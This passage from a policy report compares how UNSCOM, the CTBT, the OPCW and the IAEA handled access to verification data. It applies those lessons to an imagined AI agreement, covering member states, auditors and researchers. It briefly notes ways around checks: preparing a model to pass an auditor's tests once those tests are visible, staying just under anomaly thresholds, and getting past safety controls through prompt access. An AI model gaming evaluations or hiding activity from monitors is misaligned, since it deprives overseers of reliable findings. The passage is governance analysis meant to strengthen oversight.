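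In January 1999 American officials confirmed much of the story to the Washington Post, in an article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq and recorded the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces, hoping to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam and used the same encrypted frequencies, so the recordings also provided intelligence on his security. In 1998 the United States took over the operation, installed automatic equipment and sent the intercepts to the National Security Agency. It let only UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy see the results, and withheld from them whatever it judged irrelevant to their work, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. American officials called the extra material a bonus and said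 it had been of little use.

Formally, this was a strict need-to-know rule with only two men on the list, but a member state held the raw data and decided what they needed. UNSCOM could not tell whether it was getting everything relevant, and its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to see the raw material at the agency's headquarters. An AI secretariat that relied on one government to process its power logs would have the same problem, however carefully it chose its own readers.

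In March 1999, the Washington Post reported a second operation. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the newspaper said that American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and had hidden antennas in it to pick up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM had not known, and the eavesdropping had nothing to do with its mandate. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly, and UNSCOM's current and former chairmen denied any knowledge of it. If the report was right, a rule limiting who may open files would not have prevented the eavesdropping, because the technicians did not need to open any.

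The Arms Control Association judged at the time that the early reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, before American and British air strikes, but the reports made it harder to send UNSCOM back.

A UN panel recommended that a reformed inspectorate rely less on staff whom governments lend free of charge and more on people whom the UN employs directly (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The panel said that anyone with a contract of a year or more should be an international civil servant, whom the UN Charter bars from taking instructions from a government. It also said that everyone should sign an enforceable agreement, and that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, except for the conversation needed to clarify a tip.

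Rolf Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, saw intelligence differently. In a chapter of a 2002 Carnegie report, he argued that governments can't judge their own sources unless inspectors tell them which tips proved useful, and that this may mean sharing some internal analysis or details of inspections. He also thought the head of the information unit should come from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, because American intelligence trusted those countries' services. Choosing the head this way is practical for an inspectorate that gets much of its intelligence from the United States, but an AI agreement that included China could hardly do the same.

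The panel's rule seems safer for AI, though even brief feedback can reveal a lot. Suppose State B reports a suspected training run at State A's site every week for thirteen weeks, and the secretariat replies only that each tip was "useful" or "not useful". State B would then have a rough timetable of State A's work. To reveal less, the secretariat could answer in batches, perhaps once a year, and only on a source's overall reliability.

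UNSCOM's experience also suggests that nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. An official on a two-year loan from a defence ministry has a stronger reason to report home than a compatriot who has made a career in the secretariat. Rules on who pays staff and where they may work next would probably do more to prevent such reporting than a ban on certain nationalities, and the secretariat would lose fewer experts.

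### Weapon designs and training code

Nuclear safeguards suggest another reason to consider nationality. People often say that the IAEA restricts nuclear weapon design information to staff from states that already have such weapons. The reasoning is sound, because an inspector who has studied a bomb design can't unlearn it, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others build one. A citizen of a nuclear-weapon state who reads a newcomer's crude design could tell her government little that it doesn't already know.

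The claim has weaker support as a description of what the agency does. The confidentiality provisions in the IAEA's 1968 document base access on official duties and do not mention nationality. A nationality restriction might still come from internal assignments or from conditions that a design's owner imposes, but presenting it to AI negotiators as an established rule would be unwise.

The logic also fits AI badly. A government that already has advanced AI would gain most from State A's training code, because its own laboratories could use it at once. If the main fear is that a rival will copy the code, the safest readers come from countries without a leading laboratory, but if it is that dangerous capabilities will spread to new countries, the safest readers come from countries that already have them. A negotiator who accepted both restrictions would have nobody left to read the file. This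 is a strong argument for keeping training code and model weights at the site, where the secretariat needs fewer readers.

### The analytical cost of compartments

Restricting who can read the data leaves fewer people who might connect two facts or notice a mistake. Suppose an AI agreement has forty member states and the secretariat has ten analysts, each with access only to the data of a different four states. Each analyst can compare six pairs of states, so together they cover 60 of the 780 possible pairs. No single analyst can compare the other 720 (92%). If the same chip serial number appeared in the registers of State A and State C, one of the registers would be wrong, but most likely nobody would see both.

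Amorim's panel was concerned about this kind of problem at UNSCOM. It wanted more cross-checking between the nuclear, chemical, biological and missile teams and the unit that tracked Iraq's trade. It also wanted inspectors to know the broader purpose of their missions and to see the reports of missions they had taken part in, which implies that they had not always had this information. The panel did not blame secrecy rules for the poor flow of information, so this is only indirect evidence about compartments.

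Ritter gave more direct examples. The United States did not allow inspectors to take its aerial photographs into Iraq, so on complicated missions some went in with inadequate maps or hand-drawn sketches. Chief inspectors, including Ritter, often ignored the rule and took the photographs anyway. Israel gave the United States intelligence meant for UNSCOM, but the United States could not pass it on until its own sources confirmed it, so the intelligence piled up. Both problems came from conditions that the supplier of the information had set, the fourth part of the formal rule, and when such a condition stops people from doing their jobs, they either do the job badly or break the condition.

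Compartments also make a finding hard to challenge. Suppose an analyst calculates that the utilisation of State A's chips is 26%, which would clear State A. A colleague who suspects the figure is closer to 40% needs the power log to make her case, but under a strict reading of need to know she can't see it, because none of her tasks requires it. The secretariat could make review a task, so that a second analyst from another team opens the same log and works out the figure independently before the finding goes out. This adds one person to the list of those who can read State A's data, which seems a small drawback.

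Staff have little incentive to push for wider access. Under the OPCW's annex, managers evaluating employees must pay attention to how well each has protected confidential information. The annex has no similar instruction about sharing it. The policy requires that information reach everyone authorised to have it, whatever its classification marking, but an employee runs less risk by withholding a file from a colleague who needs it than by showing it to the wrong person.

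Drawing the compartments by subject instead of by state would reduce this problem. A specialist who could read all forty chip registers but no power logs would catch the duplicate serial number but miss a site whose power use was too high for its declared chips. Somebody has to be able to read both kinds of record, and a cross-checking team of four with access to everything might be enough. Every member state would have to accept all four, and foreign intelligence services would target them.

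Software could compare the records without showing them to a person, but the access rules would then apply to the software too. The "subjects" in Bell and LaPadula's model are running programs that act on behalf of users. Denning allowed a program's class to be set by either its user's clearance or the classes of everything it has read. If an AI system that analyses monitoring data has only its user's access, it can compare only the six pairs of states that she can. If it may read all forty registers, its output belongs to forty compartments, and she can't read the answer even when it is a single serial number. An official with the right authority would have to approve its release to her.

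An AI system that served many analysts would also need a separate session for each task, with nothing carried over. Otherwise, one analyst's files could appear in the system's answers to another. If the secretariat trained a model on the power logs, it would have to protect the model as strictly as the logs, because the model might reproduce parts of them.

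## What every member state is entitled to see

The need-to-know rule determines which secretariat staff may open State A's power log. State B, as another member, also has a claim to access, because it accepted limits on its AI work on the understanding that State A would keep to them too. How much State B can check for itself depends on a few clauses in the agreement. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, every party has a right to all the monitoring data. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every party receives a fixed list of documents and needs permission for anything else. Under nuclear safeguards, a party generally sees none of another party's declarations.

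### The test-ban treaty: all data for all parties

Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) gives every party an equal right of verification, whatever its technical or financial means (paragraph 4). Every party also has access to all data that reach the International Data Centre, the part of the secretariat in Vienna that collects and analyses the readings (paragraph 18). Paragraph 14 requires the secretariat to make available all data, raw and processed, and all its reports, and to provide "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything in storage. A party may also ask for the techniques that the analysts use.

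The main limit is confidentiality. Information is shared under paragraph 9 subject to paragraph 8, which requires the organisation to protect what it learns about civil and military activities and facilities during verification. A party that receives data in confidence must keep them confidential and use them only in connection with its rights and duties under the treaty.

These articles are not yet binding. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and 35 had done so by August 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Until then, a preparatory commission runs the network for the 187 states that have signed, so the evidence on open access comes from nearly thirty years of provisional operation.

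A recording comes from a station that the host country owns and operates. A dedicated network of satellite and land links carries it to Vienna within seconds, with a digital signature that would expose any tampering. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, software sends member states lists of detected events one, four and six hours after an event, as readings from more stations come in. Analysts then correct the lists and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radioactive particles and gases can take weeks to drift to a station, and a reviewed report follows about three days after the station collects its sample. This evidence is worth waiting for because seismic waves can't reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear.

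The same network also sends governments the raw recordings, so they don't have to wait for the analysts. It carried an average of 36 gigabytes of data and reports a day in 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That year the states' technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the new starting point for the analysts' review. The group also agreed that authorised users should receive the program's list of events, which lets a government compare what the software found with what the analysts kept. An AI secretariat that relied on automatic analysis could offer its members the same comparison.

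Many governments receive the data through a national data centre, often an earthquake institute or a radiation-monitoring agency. Each government nominates its own users through official channels, according to the CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*. Around 2013, the CTBTO allowed each member up to six institutions and 28 authorised users. By August 2025, about 2,000 people from 153 states had access, an average of thirteen per state. The other 34 signatories were also entitled to access but had not yet set it up.

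The secretariat reports where, when and how strong an event was, and each state decides for itself whether it was a nuclear test. North Korea's six announced tests show how much evidence the states can get. By the CTBTO's count, 22 stations detected the first test, in 2006, and 189 detected the sixth, in 2017. The area that probably contained the explosion shrank from 880 to 109 square kilometres, partly because the network had grown and partly because the sixth explosion was much larger. Signatories received the recordings in near real time and could do their own calculations.

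Governments with the same data can still disagree. At the end of 2025, President Trump accused China and Russia of conducting nuclear tests, though both maintain that they have kept to the moratorium on testing (European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*). All three countries have signed the treaty, so they have the same right to the network's data. But the treaty also lets a state use its own satellites and other technical means, so an accuser can rely on evidence that nobody else has seen. Equal access is still useful because other governments can check an accusation against the network's data, even when that doesn't settle the matter.

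On-site inspections under the test-ban treaty remain untried because they can begin only once the treaty is in force, so nobody knows how much of an inspector's file would reach every party. The confidentiality paragraph would matter far more for photographs of a military base than for a seismic trace. The CTBTO has a good record of open access to instrument readings, but that record does not support sharing inspection reports.

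### The OPCW: a fixed list

The OPCW applies need to know to states as well as staff, but its policy treats one need as beyond question: each party must be able to assure itself that the others are complying. Paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW annex on confidentiality therefore requires the secretariat to give every party, routinely:

- the initial and annual reports and declarations that states submit about chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and relevant civilian industry;
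- general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification;
- any other information that the convention requires the secretariat to supply to all parties.

A document can be on this list even if it is highly classified, and the OPCW policy bars states from blocking its delivery. Secretariat staff need no further approval to send it. The receiving government must protect the document at least as well as its own comparable secrets and explain on request how it does so.

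Anything beyond the list is much harder to get. State B would need a specific purpose, such as clarifying a doubt about State A's compliance or settling a dispute. The Director-General, or one senior official with delegated authority, would have to confirm the need and clear the request. The state that supplied the information, or that the information concerns, would also have to agree, so State A could usually refuse. Inspection reports are a partial exception, because the annex provides for some to be shared with other states. Where necessary, the secretariat must first make them less sensitive.

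The convention also lets one party request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another and send an observer if the inspected state accepts one. The observer may see confidential information on site, and the government that sent her is responsible for keeping it secret. A similar rule for AI could let an expert from State B watch an inspection of State A's data centre without receiving a copy of the power log.

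Diplomats once had to collect papers in person, but delivery has become easier. Diplomatic pouches can delay declarations, and therefore the planning of inspections, so the secretariat built an electronic exchange (OPCW, 2026). Under the terms described in OPCW (2025), the system can send member states documents classified up to Highly Protected. Since 2017, states have also used it to send each other letters, through the secretariat, about "transfer discrepancies" (OPCW, 2018). These arise when one country's declared exports of a chemical don't match another's declared imports.

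Chip sales would produce the same kind of mismatch. Suppose State C reports that it sold 60,000 chips to State A, whose register shows only 50,000. The two governments could look for the missing 10,000 through the secretariat without sending the correspondence to every member. If the chips weren't found, the other members would have good reason to want to know.

### The IAEA: declarations stay with the agency

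The IAEA's 1972 model for safeguards agreements, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids the agency to publish or communicate what it learns to "any State, organization or person". Other governments therefore have no more right to the information than the press does. The model makes an exception for the agency's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, and for staff who need the information for their duties. Even they may receive specific information about a country only to the extent that the agency's work requires.

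Inspectors and analysts at the IAEA see the detailed accounts of a country's nuclear material, while the Board mostly receives their conclusions, which the secretariat reports each year in a Safeguards Implementation Report. The secretariat can give the Board more detail on a troubled case, but the model agreement gives a member without a seat on the Board no right to see the underlying declaration. If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Statute requires it to inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Most members are therefore entitled to be told about a violation, but not to check the evidence that a country has complied.

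The rules on publication became stricter. Under the 1968 safeguards document, the Board could decide on its own to publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards. The 1972 model also requires the consent of the states directly concerned before the agency publishes summarised information on nuclear material. It lets a state ask inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so that this information stays out of the agency's files.

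The prohibition binds the agency but not the state that made the declaration, so State A could still give State B a copy of its own records, for example to calm a dispute. But State B couldn't be sure the copy matched what the secretariat had received unless the secretariat was allowed to confirm it.

### Why the entitlements differ

A seismic record usually reveals little about the country that supplies it. A station in Norway that picks up an explosion in North Korea also records local earthquakes and quarry blasts, but few governments mind if others know about those. Norway would gain little by withholding the recording, because stations in other countries detect the same waves. Although North Korea never signed the treaty, 189 stations recorded its sixth test.

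A chemical declaration or a nuclear plant design contains information about the country that supplies it. Few outsiders could produce the same document, and a competitor or thief could use it for purposes unrelated to compliance. Site plans and customer lists are even more sensitive.

Sensitivity doesn't fully explain what member states get to see, though. The OPCW and the IAEA both collect declarations about civilian industry, but only the OPCW passes them to every party. Part of the reason may be that a detailed account of where a country keeps its plutonium would be more useful to a thief than a factory's yearly output of an industrial chemical. But the systems also differ in who judges compliance. Under the test-ban treaty, each state judges for itself and needs the evidence, whereas under safeguards the IAEA draws the conclusion, and other governments can manage with less evidence if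 they trust it.

Before arguing about particular records, negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide whether State B should make its own judgement or rely on the secretariat's. They could not copy the IAEA's clause if they wanted State B to judge for itself. Relying on the secretariat would let them give State B much less information, but a new secretariat would first have to earn State B's trust.

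The wide rule is a problem for State A because its closest rival would be an authorised reader. The test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both require governments to use confidential data only for treaty purposes. This restriction works fairly well for a seismic trace, but an engineer from State B who learned from a power log how State A's laboratory recovers from crashes could use the lesson at home, and no inspector could prove where she had learned it.

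Ordinary leaks would become more likely too. If forty member states each had thirteen users, the CTBTO's current average, 520 people could open the log. Suppose each had, independently, a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.999^520 ≈ 0.41

or 41%, compared with about 1% if only ten analysts had access. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but any similar figure would show the same thing: a secretariat should send a record to every member only if it could live with a leak.

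### State A's records under each rule

The table shows what State B would routinely receive if an AI agreement copied each rule, assuming that annual declarations include the chip register and training runs and that State B has no seat on the governing board.

| State A's record | Test-ban rule | OPCW rule | IAEA rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reading for every minute | All of it, almost live | Nothing, unless State A agrees | Nothing |
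| Register of all chips | All of it | All of it | Nothing |
| Declaration of one training run | All of it | All of it | Nothing |
| Training code and model weights | Everything the secretariat held, unless the confidentiality clause covered it | Nothing; they stay at the site | Nothing; inspectors examine them at the site |
| Whistleblower's report | Everything, unless the confidentiality clause covered it | Nothing, unless State A agrees | Nothing |
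| Compute estimate for one quarter | The estimate, and the method on request | Whatever a general report contains | Nothing |
| List of flagged anomalies | All of it | Nothing, unless State A agrees | Nothing |
| Finding on compliance | None; State B judges for itself | Whatever a general report contains | A finding that State A has broken the agreement |
| Yearly computing total for the region | The total | The total, if a general report contains it | The total, if the board publishes it with the consent of the states concerned |

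None of the three rules suits the whistleblower's report, because none was written with a secret informant in mind. A right of access for "all parties" includes the party under suspicion, so State A could read the report about its own data centre and work out who wrote it. Under the OPCW's consent rule, the secretariat would have to ask State A's permission to show the report to State B, and the request alone would reveal that somebody had talked. An AI agreement would need a separate clause under which no government, including the one the report concerns, has a right to see the report.

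The anomaly list raises a milder form of the same problem. State A will learn of an anomaly at its own site as soon as the secretariat asks it for an explanation. Under the test-ban rule, it could also see the anomalies at other states' sites and learn from them what tends to attract attention.

### Which AI data resemble seismic records

State A's power log belongs with its site plans and process settings, even though it consists of continuous, timestamped machine readings like a seismic record. A power meter measures only the building it is connected to, whereas a seismometer can pick up events on the other side of the world. The log describes State A's own machines in great detail, and no other country has a copy.

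The AI records most like seismic data are those that somebody outside State A can make. Examples include satellite pictures of a new data centre and State C's count of the chips it has sold to State A, which State C can report whether or not State A wants it to. Members could share such records widely with little harm to State A, because a determined rival could often obtain them anyway.

Even an export record becomes sensitive if it contains enough detail. A quarterly total of the chips State C shipped to State A reveals roughly how fast State A is adding computing power. A list broken down by buyer reveals which laboratory is expanding, and the OPCW would treat it as a list of customers with quantities sold. Every member could see the total, and the secretariat could keep the list to trace missing chips.

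Incident reports divide in a similar way. If an AI system in State A is spreading harmful code through foreign networks, other countries need to know within hours what to look for. Making every member wait for a full report would protect nobody. The early alert resembles a tsunami warning, and 22 states had agreements with the CTBTO to use its data for such warnings by the end of 2025. A later report on why the laboratory's safeguards failed could contain much of its security design, which would make it closer to a site plan.

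The secretariat could also make a sensitive record safer to share by removing detail that a check on compliance doesn't need. Take the daily averages that State A might supply in place of its power log. Suppose a training job crashes and the site's consumption falls from 100 to 40 megawatts for thirty minutes. The minute-by-minute log shows the crash plainly, but the day's average falls by only

60 × 30 / 1,440 = 1.25 megawatts

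which a change in the weather could also cause. The average over the full ninety days stays exactly the same, so State B could still see that the machines were busy throughout. It could also see the start and end of a long run if the machines stood idle before and after, and State A might reasonably dislike that. Weekly averages would blur those dates further but make a short hidden run harder to spot.

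State B doesn't need the full chip register for its check either, because comparing serial numbers across registers is the secretariat's job. It needs the number of chips, their type, the ninety daily averages, the declared training run and the secretariat's assumed utilisation figure. With about a hundred numbers, instead of 129,600 power readings and a register of 50,000 chips, it could repeat the calculation that produced 1.6 × 10^26 operations and see how much the result depends on the assumed 40% utilisation.

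Sharing the formula for the compute estimate with members is reasonable, but the secretariat could keep the thresholds for flagging anomalies to itself. The test-ban treaty gives members a right to the analysts' techniques, which goes too far for AI. A government that knows how seismologists work will still have trouble muffling a large explosion, but if State A knew that the secretariat ignored any discrepancy below 5%, it could hide about 8 × 10^24 operations in a quarter by staying just under that limit.

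An AI agreement could therefore copy the OPCW's basic design, a fixed list of information that every member state can see however it is classified. The list would include State B's hundred numbers, export totals and incident alerts. Training code and model weights would stay at the site, as the most sensitive designs can under nuclear safeguards. The list would have to be broad, because the OPCW's consent rule lets a state under suspicion refuse almost any request for information that isn't on it.

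The test-ban treaty has a partial remedy for such a refusal. A party that suspects another of a test can demand an explanation, directly or through the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, and the other party must answer within 48 hours. A question about chip utilisation would probably take longer to answer, perhaps two weeks. State A could still withhold its power log from State B, but it would have to account to the council for the missing 0.6 × 10^26 operations by a fixed date.

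## Access for auditors, researchers and the public

Three groups besides the member governments would have reasons to see State A's records. Auditors test whether a claim is true, or whether the body that checks claims is reliable. Researchers want to improve the secretariat's methods or use the data for their own studies. The public, including journalists and campaigners, wants to know whether states keep the agreement and whether the secretariat is doing its job.

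Auditors, researchers and the public need different access because they have different purposes. An auditor may have to read State A's whole power log, but she can report her conclusion in a sentence. A researcher can often manage with a small part of the log and no site name, but she has to publish, and other scientists must be able to follow how she got her result. The public doesn't need the log if it gets regular, independently checked reports.

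*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) finds a similar order among people who check AI products today. Trusted outside auditors usually see some of a system's internals and regulators sometimes see all of them, while outside researchers and ordinary users can only give the system inputs and see its outputs.

A contract can turn an outsider into an insider. The OPCW's policy defines "release" as disclosure to people whom the organisation neither employs nor contracts and whom no member state has authorised. The need-to-know rule therefore governs what an auditor under contract may read, while showing a record to a researcher who has no contract or state authorisation counts as release.

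### Auditing an AI company

Most work on auditors' access concerns AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine a company's models, its computing hardware and how that hardware is used, and how the company makes decisions. They would draw on sources including compute records, incident reports, meeting notes and staff interviews. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors see for themselves and how much they take on trust. The dates in the table are estimates from January 2026, and those for the upper three levels assume that someone invests in the necessary tools.

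| Level | What the auditor gets | What she can still miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks with several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed training runs | $300,000 to $600,000; already piloted |
| AAL-2 | Months with some internals of the main systems, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
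| AAL-3 | Years with every model, the training data and full compute records, and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and destructive tests of sample chips | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

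Suppose the laboratory that runs State A's data centre passes an AAL-2 audit. The auditor has reproduced some of the laboratory's safety tests and sampled its logs, but an AAL-2 audit can't detect undisclosed training runs, so the 0.6 × 10^26 operations missing from State A's declaration remain unexplained. An AAL-3 audit could find a large hidden run if the compute records were good enough. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 to withstand a well-funded, determined cheat, and they call it "treaty-grade" because they have uses like US-Chinese cooperation in mind, but they judged it infeasible when they wrote. Until AAL-4 is feasible, company audits can support an agreement's monitoring but can't replace it.

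Deeper access requires stronger safeguards. Auditors might work at the company's offices or on monitored, company-issued devices, and the lead auditor might divide the work so that few people see the most sensitive parts. The auditor's tests also need protection, because a company that can watch them can prepare its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both parties during tests on sealed chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

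*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of what outside testers need to find out whether one model can do dangerous things. It proposes three Access Levels, each including the one before.

- Access Level 1 lets testers send prompts to the model and read its answers and its written reasoning. They can also use versions without safety training, switch off the safety filters, and learn which topics the company left out of the training data.
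- Access Level 2 lets them train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The company also describes its own tests in detail.
- Access Level 3 opens the model's internal workings, a breakdown of the training data, and the company's full internal test reports.

Companies have granted parts of Level 2. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters. But no outsider had tried Level 3 on a model whose weights the company keeps private. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, also had only about a week, although the European code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

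The danger grows with each level. At Level 2, for example, testers see word probabilities and can use them to work out parts of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this danger with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, records of what each tester opens, and an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. They think the leading companies could offer Level 2 access now.

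*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks of access in more detail. The paper, which the Royal United Services Institute published with Google's support, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates most combinations of access type and harm as low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous type. Permission to send prompts is among the least dangerous, but it still rates high for one harm, getting around the safety controls.

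The paper lists technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for each harm. Those against model theft include sealed computing environments, security screening of testers and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Stolen passwords and accounts left open make almost every other attack easier, so Hurel and colleagues want hardware security keys and automatically expiring logins for every audit.

The category in the matrix closest to monitoring data is computing infrastructure, which includes hardware, power and cooling specifications. The matrix rates this category low for the risk of helping a thief reconstruct a model, but high for the risks of stolen passwords and lingering access. If the same holds for State A's data centre, an auditor with a live connection to its meters is a bigger risk than an auditor with a copy of last quarter's readings. This conclusion is tentative because Hurel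 and colleagues call their ratings indicative and left government regulators out of their study. A secretariat would have to draw up its own matrix.

Most auditors have to know what to ask for, but in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators standing access to the company's safety practices, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei conceded in his essay that the company's own reports run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. In November Amodei went further and set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the third principle as "Embedded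 Evaluators With Employee-Like Access".

An evaluator who works among a company's staff may hear informally that a training run went wrong and can ask about it promptly. She may also come to like the people she is supposed to check. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits, and from AAL-3 upward they want someone other than the company to pay for the audit. "Employee-like" access could also be fairly limited if the company applies need-to-know restrictions to its own employees.

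### Auditing the secretariat

An auditor of an AI secretariat would read secrets that belong to State A and the other member states, whereas a company's auditor mostly reads secrets that belong to the company, which has agreed to show them. If State A could still withhold consent, a contract between the auditor and the secretariat would not be enough, and the auditor might never see the files behind the most disputed findings. The agreement among the member states could prevent this by naming the auditor as an authorised reader from the start.

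She would also ask different questions: whether the compute estimates are right, whether analysts treat State A and State B alike, and whether staff follow the rules on confidential files. At the OPCW, the Office of Internal Oversight checks whether staff follow those rules, and it must stay separate from the units that run the confidentiality system. That is better than letting those units check themselves. But Brundage and colleagues consider a company's internal auditors too dependent to provide credible assurance alone, and the same objection applies to an office inside a secretariat.

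An outside auditor would not have to read everything. Suppose the secretariat makes 400 compute estimates a year, one per quarter for each of a hundred sites. The auditor picks 30 at random, receives the raw data for those 30 only, and repeats the calculations. If 40 of the 400 estimates are wrong, the chance that her sample contains at least one of them is about

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

or 96%, and she has read only 7.5% of the power readings. If just four estimates are wrong, her chance falls to roughly one in four. Random sampling is therefore a good way to catch sloppy work and a poor way to catch a single falsified finding. For that, she would need the right to pick some cases herself, for example after a complaint from a member state or a tip from an analyst.

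The auditor should report directly to the member states, because a head of secretariat who received the report first could soften it. As a further check on company audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. In an AI agreement, the governing board could take on that role if it could see the auditor's full report and question her about it.

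### The test-ban organisation's researchers

The CTBTO has two published sets of terms for scientists. The first, CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, covers organisations that do scientific work for the secretariat. Access proceeds in six steps:

1. The organisation submits a proposal that states whether it needs data and for what purpose.
2. If the secretariat accepts, the contract sets the terms of access. A need that nobody foresaw requires an amendment.
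3. The contractor receives only the data necessary for its task. The secretariat holds back its analyses of specific verification cases and any bulletins that incorporate its criteria for screening events.
4. The contract names no more than three people who may request data.
5. The secretariat monitors what they retrieve and ends their access with the contract. They may not pass the data on.
6. Before publishing or presenting anything, the contractor sends the secretariat a copy. If the secretariat raises no objection within five working days, the contractor may go ahead.

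The third step lets a contractor study the signals but not see the secretariat's opinion of which ones look suspicious. An AI secretariat would want to protect roughly the same information. It might give a researcher power readings without the list of flagged anomalies.

The second set of terms applies to the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), through which scientists who do no work for the secretariat can get free data. Their projects range from tracking whale sounds to improving the software that detects events, according to CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts*. According to CTBTO's *vDec* page, the programme is generally open only to organisations, and each project gets data for a limited period and area. Every participant and someone who can legally bind the organisation must sign a confidentiality contract. The limit of three authorised people and the ban on passing data on are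 the same as for contractors, but the CTBTO also asks for each authorised person's nationality. Researchers may publish their results but not the raw data.

The vDEC conditions don't mention advance copies or the five working days, but they place every contract under the policy that member states approved and link to the document containing the contractor rules. A vDEC user would have to read her contract to find out whether the secretariat sees her paper before publication.

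These terms would suit some AI research. Suppose a university group wants a better way to estimate chip utilisation, on which the dispute about State A's declaration depends. It asks for two weeks of power readings from ten sites, or 201,600 numbers. It doesn't need the sites' names, and it can use percentages of each site's peak instead of megawatts. The secretariat should also remove the dates, because a jump in power on the day a laboratory is known to have begun a training run would identify the site.

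The group can keep its promise not to share the readings only if it keeps them secure. Hurel and colleagues note that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The secretariat could let researchers read the most sensitive records under supervision, or answer their questions without showing them the records, using privacy-preserving computation or added statistical noise.

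### Vetted researchers in EU law

The CTBTO decides who may study its data, whereas the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, takes that decision away from the company that holds the data. Article 40 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", such as damage to elections or child protection. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services as a very large search engine in August 2026, so the law now applies to an AI company.

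National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, rule on requests for platforms' non-public data. The Irish coordinator is responsible for most of the platforms. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a conference talk in which Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, described the application process. Applicants must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the result, and show that they can't get the data elsewhere. They also need a data management plan and must meet international security standards. A study of three platforms takes three applications, and the coordinators send questions back over several rounds. By mid-September 2026, the coordinators had approved no requests.

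The zero may partly reflect how new the procedure is. Even so, it shows that an independent gatekeeper can unintentionally block research as thoroughly as a self-interested one. A coordinator will have to answer for approving a request that ends in a leak, but making a researcher wait another six months is unlikely to attract press coverage.

*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) describes another weakness, which is that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data". Platforms have used this gap to interpret the word as meaning only aggregated, anonymised, ready-made datasets. An AI agreement that promised researchers "monitoring data" without defining it could have the same problem. The group studying utilisation might ask for power readings and receive quarterly totals, which would be useless for its purpose. The agreement could prevent this by listing the kinds of raw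 and processed data that researchers may request.

Article 40's purpose gives it one clear advantage over the CTBTO's terms. The contractor rules exist to help develop the monitoring network, and the CTBTO has to consider a vDEC project viable. Under Article 40, European researchers have a right to look for harm that a platform causes, whether or not the platform thinks the study is worthwhile.

### What the public may read

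A citizen with no institution behind her can't use either route, so what she learns depends on the rules for release. Under Part VII of the OPCW's policy, the Director-General may publish information only if it has no confidentiality mark and also belongs to one of three categories:

- general information about how the convention is working that does not relate to any particular state;
- facts about the organisation itself, apart from its security and its staff's private affairs;
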